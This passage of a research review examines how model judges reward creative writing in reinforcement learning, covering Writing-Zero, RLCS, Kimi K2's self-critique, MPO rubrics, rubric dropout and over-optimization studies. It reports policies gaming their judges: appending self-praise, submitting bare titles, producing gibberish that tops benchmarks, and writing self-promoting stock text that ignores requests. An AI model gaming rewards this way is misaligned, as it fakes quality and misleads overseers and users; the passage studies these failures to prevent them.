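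Jia's team trained one version of Writing-Zero with two votes per comparison. Its in-house score rose from 3.84 to 3.86 and its WritingBench score from 8.29 to 8.35. The team takes this as a sign that a more accurate reward trains a better writer, but differences this small don't mean much without repeated training runs. The reward rule also changed, because a text now had to win both votes to earn +1. If the judge is only guessing between a text and the reference, the text wins both votes a quarter of the time, and its average reward falls from 0 to −0.5. The team leaves open whether a split vote should earn 0 instead of −1.

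### Is the reward verifiable?

Jia and colleagues say their judge turns subjective assessments into "reliable verifiable rewards". This fairly describes how they trained the judge. A program checks whether the judge gave the higher score to the text recorded as preferred, and that check is exact, even though the preference is somebody's opinion.

That description is much less convincing for the writer's training, because no recorded preference exists for a story that the policy has only just produced. The +1 has the same form as the reward for a correct sum, but it means only that a model that matches human choices 57.5% of the time rated this story above another. The only way to check that verdict is to ask another judge.

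Eval RM is such a judge. The team trained it on earlier responses to the 211 test requests, together with human annotations, and used it to score new models on the same requests. It is a scalar reward model, the kind of judge whose weaknesses Writing-Zero was supposed to avoid. The team reports that its scores correlate strongly with human judgments but gives no figure. Some agreement is to be expected because it was trained on the same requests, and it may still misjudge a policy that writes differently from the earlier models.

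A gain on Eval RM is better evidence than a rising reward, because Writing-Zero never trained against Eval RM and so had no direct chance to learn its quirks. But the scalar-trained model never trained against WritingBench either, and it still scored 8.87 there for text that was often unreadable. A blind comparison of the two models would have been more persuasive than either score.

### RLCS: screenwriters' choices and unanimous models

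*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from another Alibaba team, describes Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling (RLCS), which keeps the random reference and the +1 or −1 reward but trains the judge on different data. Professional screenwriters labeled more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro then explained its own verdicts on the pairs, and the team kept about 1,400 examples in which it agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation came first. The team used the remaining human-labeled pairs for reinforcement learning, along with further pairs on which several language models all agreed in both orders.

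The unanimity rule removes verdicts that depend on the order of the two texts, but not biases that the models share. The screenwriters' labels may correct some of those biases, depending on the mix of human and model labels.

Li and colleagues also changed how much each verdict counts in training. They measured the judge's confidence by how evenly its probabilities were spread over possible next words. To make training focus less on what the judge already does well, they count confident correct verdicts half as much, and confident mistakes and hesitant correct verdicts one and a half times as much.

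The finished RLCS judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of the 500 pairs they labeled, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size. This gap is the reverse of Writing-Zero's, so it is not surprising that the RLCS judge trains the better writer.

The human evidence is also considerably stronger. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred RLCS stories to those of a standard scalar-trained model 66.8% of the time and preferred the other model's 20.9% of the time, with the rest tied. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 59.1% and 25.4%. When only the judge was changed and the rest of the training method stayed the same, annotators preferred RLCS stories 62.7% of the time. This last comparison is the cleanest sign so far that a pairwise judge can train a model to write better stories than a scalar judge can. But the result may owe as much to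 the weakness of that particular scalar judge, which at 54.1% accuracy was barely better than guessing.

### UniCreative: criteria written before the judge sees the texts

In Writing-Zero, the judge has both texts when it writes its principles, so it can choose principles that suit the text it already prefers. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Baidu and two Chinese universities, instead has a critic model write five criteria from the request alone. For a wedding blessing, the critic listed emotional resonance, creativity, conciseness, cultural appropriateness and beauty of language. The judge then reads the criteria and both texts and picks the better one without scoring either.

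This judge learned from the 43,000 LitBench pairs and about 6,000 pairs of short Chinese greetings, with the order of the texts swapped half the time. The largest version, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 80.7% on LitBench, slightly above the 78% scored by Fein and colleagues' reward models. Wei and colleagues describe the 80.7% as agreement with commercial language models. But the scores they give for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 match those Fein and colleagues reported for agreement with Reddit votes, so the 80.7% probably measures agreement with Reddit votes too.

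The judge compares each text with a randomly chosen response to the same prompt, and the writer earns +2 for a win and −2 for a loss. Fixed rules then subtract 5 if a long piece lacks an outline or a short piece has one, and up to 5 more if the length is wrong. These rules can easily outweigh the judge. A long story that wins its comparison but has no outline gets 2 − 5 = −3, which is less than the −2 for a losing story that has one. The larger models learn to plan long pieces and write short ones directly, which the team describes as an emergent "meta-cognitive ability", but the outline rule explicitly rewards this behavior.

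The evidence that the 8B model improved at longer writing comes from WritingBench, where its score rose from 77.11 to 82.42 out of 100. That is a sizeable gain, but a model that produced gibberish got the highest WritingBench score in the Writing-Zero experiments.

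## Kimi K2: a model that grades its own writing against rubrics

The judges in the Writing-Zero experiments were fully trained before the writer's training began, so any weakness in them lasted throughout it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead had the writer judge its own work, and kept training it as a judge while it learned to write. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the resulting general-purpose model, which has about a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). During reinforcement learning, programs computed the rewards for mathematics and code, while K2 judged its own responses to creative writing and other open-ended requests.

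### Three kinds of rubric

Moonshot first trained K2 to judge responses, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them. Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns the ranking into a numerical reward. The update subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

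The critic's core rubrics describe the assistant Moonshot wants. "Clarity and relevance" favors succinct answers without long lists. "Conversational fluency and engagement" favors natural dialogue, useful observations and a fitting tone. "Objective and grounded interaction" penalizes flattery and remarks about the request itself.

Prescriptive rubrics are meant to block known tricks. One forbids opening with a compliment such as "Good question!", and another forbids any sentence explaining why the response is good. Jia and colleagues found that their scalar-trained writing model appended this kind of self-praise. A written ban is easy to add, but it works only on tricks somebody has already noticed, and here it still depends on the critic to enforce it.

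Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request. The technical report doesn't include any of them, but a rubric for a eulogy might require it to mention something specific that the dead person did. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, K2 may weigh it against its "internal priors", which presumably means its existing preferences.

The core rubrics describe a good chat reply, and none of them covers plot, character, imagery or originality, although creativity is one of the qualities Moonshot wants the method to improve. A critic that applied "eliminate unnecessary detail" to the lighthouse story might well penalize the details that made the keeper interesting. K2's standard for fiction must therefore come mostly from the preference data, the data team's rubrics and K2's own leanings.

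Moonshot admits that, as a side effect, K2 may sound more certain than it should. The rules penalize disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" (though neither of the two printed rules mentions hedging), and the clarity rubric rewards a single definite answer. An essay in which the writer thinks aloud and changes their mind could lose to one that simply asserts a view. Moonshot doesn't discuss fiction here, but the critic might likewise prefer a story that states what the keeper feels over one that leaves it open.

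### From sums to stories

While K2 trains on tasks that a program can check, Moonshot uses K2's attempts to keep updating the critic. The technical report doesn't specify the training objective. In the simplest version, K2 would produce two answers to 17 + 25, the program would confirm that 42 is right, and Moonshot would train the critic to rank that answer above the other.

A good reason to want a critic that changes is that a fixed judge may stop giving useful rewards once the policy writes differently (*EvoRS*, 2026).

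Moonshot also claims that the updates ground the critic's subjective judgments in verifiable data, so that progress on checkable tasks improves the critic's judgment of tasks with no right answer. It offers no experiment to support this claim, and doesn't report how often the critic agrees with human readers or what happens to K2's writing without the updates.

Training on checkable tasks could plausibly improve some of the critic's judgments about writing. K2's checkable tasks include instructions about length and style, and a separate check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. A critic trained on such cases might get better at noticing that a story ignored half its prompt, or that a character speaks after dying. It is much harder to see how training on correct arithmetic could help it judge whether a line of dialogue is funny.

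Tests of existing judges give little support to a strong version of the assumption. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are both built for reasoning, yet they did no better than guessing on the English WritingPreferenceBench pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 barely beat GPT-4.1 on the Reddit pairs that Fein and colleagues collected. Nobody in these studies trained a critic on checkable problems and then tested how well it judged stories, so the results don't refute Moonshot's assumption. But if skill at checkable problems carried over easily to judging writing, these models should have done better.

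*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses the same idea more safely. Its reward model scores the evidence that a policy extracts while answering questions about long documents. The team then retrains the reward model on scores that are consistent with the outcome. This is safer because the checked results come from the same task the reward model judges, whereas Moonshot needs what its model learns on one task to carry over to a very different one.

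Training a model in one role can also make it worse at another, if the two kinds of training push its parameters in conflicting directions. *RubricEM* (2026) trains a single model both to solve tasks and to reflect on its attempts. Its theoretical analysis of why this might help assumes that the two directions are compatible. Moonshot's scheme similarly depends on compatibility between learning to recognize correct answers and learning to recognize good prose.

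### The evidence that K2 writes well

On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, where a language model picks the winners, K2 had a win rate of 85.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came next with 72.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 68.5%. On the same benchmark's hard prompts, K2's win rate was 54.5%. Moonshot calls both results state of the art, although its table gives Claude Opus 4 59.7% on the hard prompts.

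K2's large lead in writing may mean that it writes better. But K2 was also trained to earn high grades from itself, and might have learned habits that other language models also grade highly. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the unreadable Writing-Zero model topped WritingBench.

K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models in Chatbot Arena on July 17, 2025, based on more than 3,000 user votes. Those votes cover every sort of request, so they are weak evidence of how well it writes stories. In Moonshot's private test of open-ended Chinese requests, K2 beat ChatGPT-4o 65.4% of the time and lost 17.0%, with similar results against Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot doesn't say who or what judged these comparisons.

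These results don't show how much self-critique contributed to K2's writing. They all compare K2 with other companies' models, which differ from it in almost every way, and Moonshot reports no version of K2 trained without self-critique. Other parts of K2's training could also have improved its writing. Moonshot made K2's word choices more random early in training, so that it would try more varied responses, and reduced the randomness later. It also mixed hand-picked texts into reinforcement learning and penalized responses that exceeded a length limit.

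### What Moonshot did next

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents its generative reward models as an extension of K2's self-critique. Alongside automated checks, these models now judge coding agents, search agents and the artifacts that agents produce. Their criteria include helpfulness, the right level of detail and the aesthetic quality of the output. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to make reward hacking harder and avoid fitting the model to a single set of preferences.

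The account of these reward models doesn't mention updating them on verifiable tasks, so it is unclear whether Moonshot kept that part of the method. K2.5's main results also don't include a creative-writing benchmark. K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was released in July 2026. Kimi's announcement doesn't make clear whether K3 still grades its own writing. It left the details of training to a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), whose abstract highlights reinforcement learning.

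### A judge trained on deliberately bad greetings

A judge can also learn from texts designed to fool it. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to short Chinese greetings, such as those sent at New Year or when a friend buys a car. A Generator writes bad greetings that are hard to tell from good ones, and a Detector marks each greeting 1 for good or 0 for bad. When the Detector's mark disagrees with a reference label, a Reflector diagnoses the mistake and gives advice, such as putting more weight on emotional flatness. This process gradually improves the Detector's written instructions.

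The judge changes only during this contest. The team then uses the finished instructions to reward a separate writer, Qwen2.5-7B. The judge has therefore been adjusted using the Generator's bad greetings, but not using whatever the writer produces in response to the reward.

Wei and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 greetings that people had often clicked on and copied, and 1,000 that they had mostly ignored. The judge was right 85.5% of the time. Its reported precision and recall imply that it rejected only 23 of the popular greetings but accepted about 267 of the unpopular ones. Without the Reflector, it would have accepted about 456 unpopular ones, but most of the errors that remain with it still reward greetings labeled as bad.

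The scoring rule also allows unoriginal writing to pass. Language quality and creativity each count for 30%, emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness for 15% each, and richness of content for 10%. The judge gives each criterion 1 to 3 points, and a weighted average of 2 is enough to pass. A greeting with 3 for language, 1 for creativity and 2 for everything else averages 2, so if the judge follows the rule, it earns the full reward with the lowest possible mark for creativity.

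Trained human evaluators approved 95.0% of the resulting writer's greetings for popular occasions and 92.4% for ordinary ones, compared with 57.6% and 53.8% for the original Qwen model. The main alternative to this judge was a reward model trained on pairs that a panel of debating language models had selected. When both writers had first learned from sample greetings, the reward model did slightly better, with 94.6% and 91.2% against 93.0% and 90.2% for the judge. The paper concludes that the judge is better, but it compares writers with different starting points. The judge's advantage is that it could train the original model directly, whereas training with the reward model failed to converge unless the writer had first learned from sample greetings.

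None of the writers in this comparison trained against the judge's original instructions. The contest made the judge more accurate, but the results don't show that it made the greetings better.

### Rewriting the rubric as the writer learns

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which revises the judge's rubric while the writer is learning. A small model, Qwen2-1.5B, writes argumentative essays, and a much larger one scores them against the rubric. After every ten batches of essays, a third model reads a sample of the prompts, essays and scores along with the current rubric. It looks for misjudged essays, proposes more detailed criteria and merges its proposals into a new rubric. One pass through 26,013 training prompts produced 40 revisions.

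GPT-4o then compared essays from the trained writers, and the team converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Each size of judge had a separate tournament, so the ratings below are comparable only within a column.

| Judge's rubric | 32-billion-parameter judge | 72-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Revised during training (MPO) | 1168 | 1244 |
| Fixed, basic | 984 | 1111 |
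| Fixed, written by an expert | 1084 | 706 |
| Fixed, refined beforehand with GPT-4o | 970 | 1050 |
| No reinforcement learning | 794 | 889 |

With the larger judge, the model trained with MPO scores 133 Elo points higher than the model trained on the basic rubric. By the usual Elo formula, GPT-4o should prefer the MPO model's essay about 68% of the time.

The writer that got 706 in the table was trained with the expert's rubric and the larger judge. It often submitted only a title, and the judge still often gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed. The same rubric had produced the best fixed-rubric writer with the smaller judge, so neither a careful rubric nor a larger judge is enough on its own to prevent this failure. Writers trained with MPO also tried bare titles, very short essays and answers in Chinese, but Kim and colleagues report that the rubric revisions caught and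 corrected these.

MPO even beat a rubric that people had refined over more than 60 earlier training runs, in response to human scores and the tricks they saw. With the larger judge, MPO was rated 1064 and the human-refined rubric 1003. MPO's rubric changed little after the first five to ten automatic revisions. Later rubrics were stricter, and the same essays scored lower under them. They also had more points available, so a rising raw reward in MPO isn't evidence of better writing.

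GPT-4o made all of these essay comparisons, and no people checked them. In a separate experiment on summaries, GPT-4o preferred a writer trained on a rubric that GPT-4o had helped refine, although MPO's summaries overlapped more with human-written ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favors models trained to its own criteria but haven't tested this. Such a bias can't explain MPO's lead on essays, where the writer trained on the GPT-4o rubric lost, but that lead still depends on one model's judgments.

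### What a model can gain from its own criticism

A model can learn from its own criticism if it recognizes a good story more reliably than it writes one. Suppose one in five of K2's lighthouse stories has a good ending. A group of eight will then include at least one good ending 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If the critic usually spots it, training can make K2 write good endings regularly. But if only one story in 10,000 has a good ending, fewer than one group in 1,000 will contain one for the critic to reward.

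The critic is given the whole story, several alternatives and a rubric, while the writer had to choose each word before the ending existed. This should help the critic catch a contradiction or a missed instruction, but it is less clear that it helps with taste. Small open models can write fluent stories, but the two that Fein and colleagues tested were weak judges of the Reddit stories. Writing-Zero's judge, built on the same base model as its writer, was no more accurate than those two on its own test pairs, but the writer still improved on tests scored by other models. A critic may therefore be somewhat useful even if it is not much better than guessing.

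K2 can't correct a fault in its writing by grading itself if it grades that fault as a strength. Suppose it rates prose more highly when every sentence contains a simile. It will write stories full of similes, rank those with the most similes highest and learn to add more. A rubric for effective imagery won't help, because K2 also judges whether the imagery is effective. More training on mathematics won't reveal the problem either. Moonshot's preference data or its data team's rubrics might, if the people who produced them disliked the similes and K2 gave their preferences enough weight.

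Other researchers have tried to improve the critic by giving the model more roles. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) have a model evaluate its own judgments and learn from the results, because its writing soon stops improving if its judging does. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* rewards a critique when it helps another copy of the same model improve its answer. This is a better test of a critique than whether it sounds convincing. But the method uses no outside judge or known answers, so the model's own standards still determine what counts as an improvement. If every copy rates similes highly, a critique that calls for more of them could earn a reward.

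A different or larger judge might notice what the writer can't. Raychev and colleagues found that larger answer-only judges kept producing better writers even once the judge was bigger than the writer, although the ratings came from a related model. The judges in the MPO experiments were also at least 20 times the size of the writer, so their success is weak evidence about a model that judges itself. K2 is its own critic, so its judge is no larger than the writer.

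## What happens when a writer is trained hard against a judge

A judge that is right more often than not can improve a writer for a while. With enough training, though, the writer produces more of the texts that the judge overrates, and the reward keeps rising after the writing has started to get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. To observe it, they need a second judgment of the writing at every stage of training. Collecting thousands of human judgments is expensive, so most experiments use a stronger model instead and call it the gold standard, although it can also be wrong.

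### A score that peaks and then falls

The classic experiment, from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human readers. This model, the gold standard, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked how the gold standard scored the language model's responses.

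They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses, the one selected was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold-standard score of 0.48. With 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold-standard score of −0.34.

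Single questions are noisy, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. For best-of-n sampling, the formula is

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The variable d measures how far the chosen texts are from what the original model would typically write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its errors reduce that benefit. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best of 6 responses would score about 0.74 and the best of 150 would score 1.0, the peak. The best of 22,000 would score only 0.75, even though its proxy score would be the highest. The team fitted the formula on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

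Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the formula d × (α − β × log d). Larger proxies and more training data made the fall less severe. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in GRPO, had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the policy's gold score at a given distance from the original model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. Correcting for length didn't prevent it. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original experiments gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't use them to calculate how many more human choices would delay the peak by a given amount.

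Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curve might break down once policies were strong enough to do so.

### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

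In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta Superintelligence Labs and Yale ran a similar experiment with much newer models. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and had it score responses to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these examples to give the same scores. The small judges supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

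Some of the small judges gave only a score. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of these learned to do this by imitating the reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote when it scored the same texts. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold standard on a fixed test (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and what happened to the policies' gold scores.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold score late in training |
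|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics written by the gold standard | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold standard | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold standard | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from the judge that trained them, so the reward couldn't be used to identify the runs that had gone wrong. The judges' agreement scores weren't a reliable guide either. The judge with the highest agreement in the table trained policies that failed, while the 4B judge, which had the lowest, trained policies that the gold standard rated highly. Larger score-only judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Penalties for drifting, tried at four strengths, didn't prevent it either.

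When the team read the texts, they found that the policies had largely stopped doing what the requests asked and were producing stock material that argued for its own merit. These numbers alone therefore make a judge that reasons like the gold standard look like a better solution than it is. The 100 or so outputs they checked consistently took the same approach. Their instructions to gpt-oss-120b already warned about texts written to win high scores, and the texts still scored well after the team revised the instructions several times to target this pattern.

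The policies' gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A team that stopped at step 600 might have concluded that its judge was safe. DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 steps of training *DeepSeek-R1*, which looks prudent given this pattern, although no fixed number of steps is safe for every judge and policy.

### An 8B model near the top of a creative-writing benchmark

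Liu and colleagues then tested two of their trained Llama-3.1-8B models on Arena-Hard-V2. Its creative-writing section has 250 requests, and GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The benchmark also offers "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting.

| Model | Creative writing, with style control | Without style control |
|---|---|---|
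| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-score reasoning judge | 89.6% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 67.6% |

The small Llama models had never trained against GPT-4.1, and the benchmark used different requests and compared texts in pairs, but what had worked on gpt-oss-120b also worked on GPT-4.1. The model that reached 99.2% had trained against a judge that also compared texts in pairs, so pairwise judging didn't prevent the problem. The policies built on Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, which suggests that the result depends on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same approach would have worked on another company's judge.

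Liu and colleagues inspected these texts themselves and report no human ratings. Their inspection is enough for a failure this crude, because few readers would prefer a text that ignores the request. A benchmark that ranks such texts just behind o3's isn't measuring what readers want from a story. Kimi K2's lead on the same benchmark is therefore poor evidence of its quality as a writer, although there is no sign that K2 learned anything similar.

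The reasoning judges may appear successful because, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, they picked up its blind spots along with its standards. A policy that exploited those blind spots would then also score well with gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard. Judges that had learned only its scores would have had different weaknesses, and texts that exploited those would have scored poorly with it.

Raychev and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their winning judges were also the ones that worked most like the model that scored the outcome. Neither team tested whether this similarity was the cause, but it would explain why one experiment seems to favor reasoning judges and the other seems to count against them.

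### Rubrics that separate excellent answers from good ones

If judges inevitably make mistakes, it helps to know which ones do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that they are the mistakes about the best responses. In their mathematical model, training multiplies the probability of each text by a factor proportional to

e^(u/λ)

where u is the judge's ranking of the text, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If λ is 0.1, the probability of a top-ranked text grows about 148 times as much as that of a text in the middle (e⁵).

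If a judge ranks the best 40% of stories in exactly the reverse order, hard training will lead the policy towards stories that really belong at the 60th percentile. If the judge reverses the order of the worst 40% instead, the mistake hardly matters, because the policy soon stops writing stories like those.

Two very good answers often tie because they satisfy the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected answers from strong models, scored them against a first rubric and took the top two. They asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished the pair, added the difference to the rubric and repeated the process with the new top two. For a question about a patient with serious symptoms, this added the criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging, which only one of the two did.

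Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with both kinds of rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. The refined rubrics raised its win rate from 21.7% to 34.4% on health questions and from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance. Its score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on a benchmark of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. This is a useful check because GPT-4.1 had both written the training rubrics and judged the comparisons.

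Refining the rubrics delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. On pairs of strong answers, which matter most according to the theory, refinement raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 only from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors.

The study has no separate test on stories or essays. Its closest test is a set of general requests from the Chatbot Arena site, where the win rate rose from 29.7% to 35.1%, less than half the gain in health or finance. The kinds of criteria that GPT-4.1 added also give some reason for doubt. When the team sorted the changes to the health rubrics, the largest group (16.7%) required explicit statements or justifications, while only 0.5% concerned tone or the quality of communication. Being explicit helps in medical advice, but a story about a lighthouse keeper could easily get worse if the rubric required him to state his reasons.

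### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but hides a random share of its criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Scale Labs, which presented the method on September 10, 2026, calls it a one-line fix.

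Suppose one of ten criteria for the lighthouse story is a vivid opening image, and the policy has a stock sentence about gulls that always satisfies it. With the full rubric, the sentence gets those points every time. With half the criteria removed at random, it gets them only half the time, while a story that is better in many respects still scores higher under almost any selection. On average, dropout doesn't change which texts score higher. It makes the reward noisier for texts whose advantage depends on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of narrow tricks. The team presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

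Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward the same opening and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore also tried removing similar criteria together.

Their experiment gives the clearest numbers for the rise and fall. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold standard, also scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined. GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept climbing to 72%, and the gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then, the policy's answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran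 to the maximum length.

Removing half the criteria barely changed the peak but reduced the later decline. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the gold score was higher than with ordinary training, by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 points on science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Removing 60% of the medical criteria left the score slightly below that of ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

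The medical gain is uncertain because the team ran nearly every configuration only once. They repeated one, a 4B model on medical questions with half the criteria removed, and the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. Ordinary training scored 23.2%, so dropout gained three points in one run and nothing in the other. The science result at 8B is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues didn't test dropout on prose. It might well discourage stock openings and endings, and the policies trained with it kept more variety in their word choices. But dropout can't correct a judge that misapplies the criteria. With half the medical criteria removed in training, GPT-4o mini still gave credit that the gold standard didn't on 37.2% of all criteria, compared with 40.4% without dropout. And if most of a story rubric's criteria reward the same polished manner in different words, a random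 half of them usually will too.

### When the gold standard is also a model

Gao and colleagues' riddle shows how far a gold standard's scores can be from a reader's judgment. The proxy's top choice from 30,000 responses was a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold standard scored that sentence 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge", though almost anyone who heard the riddle would choose the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curve measures the gap between the proxy and the gold standard, but not any gap between the gold standard and what people want.

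A falling gold score is still informative. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias, such as scoring everything two points too low, can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. The two judges must increasingly disagree about what the policy writes. When answers are full of placeholder lists, it is easy to see which judge is right, but with fiction it might not be. A policy could move towards a stranger style that good readers enjoy but the gold judge marks down, and the gold score would fall in the same way.

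A rising gold score is much weaker evidence, as Liu and colleagues' policies show, because it may mean either that the writing is improving or that the policy has found a weakness both judges share. Using one model both to teach the small judges and to score the outcome cleanly tests how well they imitate it, but hides any mistakes they learned from it. Using a gold judge from another company, as Yang's team did, reduces this risk, but language models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

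The risk is greater for stories than for medical answers, because the available gold standards are worse at judging them. The best untrained judge in Fein and colleagues' comparison disagreed with Reddit readers on 27% of pairs. If a model like that were the gold standard for fiction, the writing could get worse for readers well before the gold score began to fall.

Reading the outputs is an easy safeguard, and it is how researchers found both the self-promoting texts here and the gibberish from Writing-Zero's scalar-trained model. But it mainly catches obvious failures. A reader may enjoy each of ten lighthouse stories and notice only at the tenth that they all end the same way. To find the point at which more training makes stories worse for people, researchers would have to save the policy at regular intervals and have readers compare its stories blind, which none of these studies did.

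## RLMR and LongWriter-Zero: rewarding what can be counted or checked

Many writing requests include requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, a set number of lines or a sentence that must appear. However long a policy trains against a word counter, it can't get 900 words counted as 500. Developers can reward meeting such requirements directly and leave only the rest to a judge. The result depends on how they combine the two rewards and how much of good writing they can express as checkable requirements.

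### RLMR: a penalty for breaking the rules

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, combines a quality score with a compliance check. The quality score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 200,000 human-labeled comparisons. A second model lists the constraints in the prompt and checks whether the text meets all of them. Missing one constraint counts the same as missing all of them, because the team considers partial compliance as useless as none.

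Simply averaging a quality score and a compliance score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, can reinforce a text that breaks a rule, even though such a text can never score above one that complies. This can happen because GRPO compares each text with the group's mean, which is low when most of the group breaks the rule. Suppose three of four stories exceed the word limit, so they score 0 for compliance, and their quality scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The fourth scores 1 for compliance and 0.3 for quality. The averages are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.40. The first story is above the mean, so the update reinforces it even though it is too long.

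RLMR (Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards) instead calculates a penalty for each group, large enough to push every rule-breaking text below the mean. Suppose four lighthouse stories score 8, 7, 6 and 5 for quality, and the first exceeds the word limit. A penalty p lowers its score to 8 − p and the group mean from 6.5 to 6.5 − p/4. The story falls below the mean when

8 − p < 6.5 − p/4

which requires a penalty above 2. For n texts, the general rule is

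penalty ≥ (n × best rule-breaking score + n × margin − sum of all scores) / number of compliant texts

The margin sets how far below the mean the highest-scoring story that breaks the rules must fall after the penalty. With a margin of 1, the penalty here is (32 + 4 − 26) / 3, or about 3.33. The first story's advantage changes from +1.34 to −1.10. The advantage of the story that scored 6 rises from −0.45 to +0.37, because the penalty lowers the mean below 6. The lowest-scoring story also complied, but its advantage is still negative.

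If only the weakest story had complied, the same formula would give a penalty of 10 and leave that story with an advantage of +1.70. Training would then push the policy toward the weakest story in the group. That may be right when the word limit really matters, but it makes the checker's mistakes harmful, because one false alarm can turn the best story into a negative example.

### Which constraints a program can check

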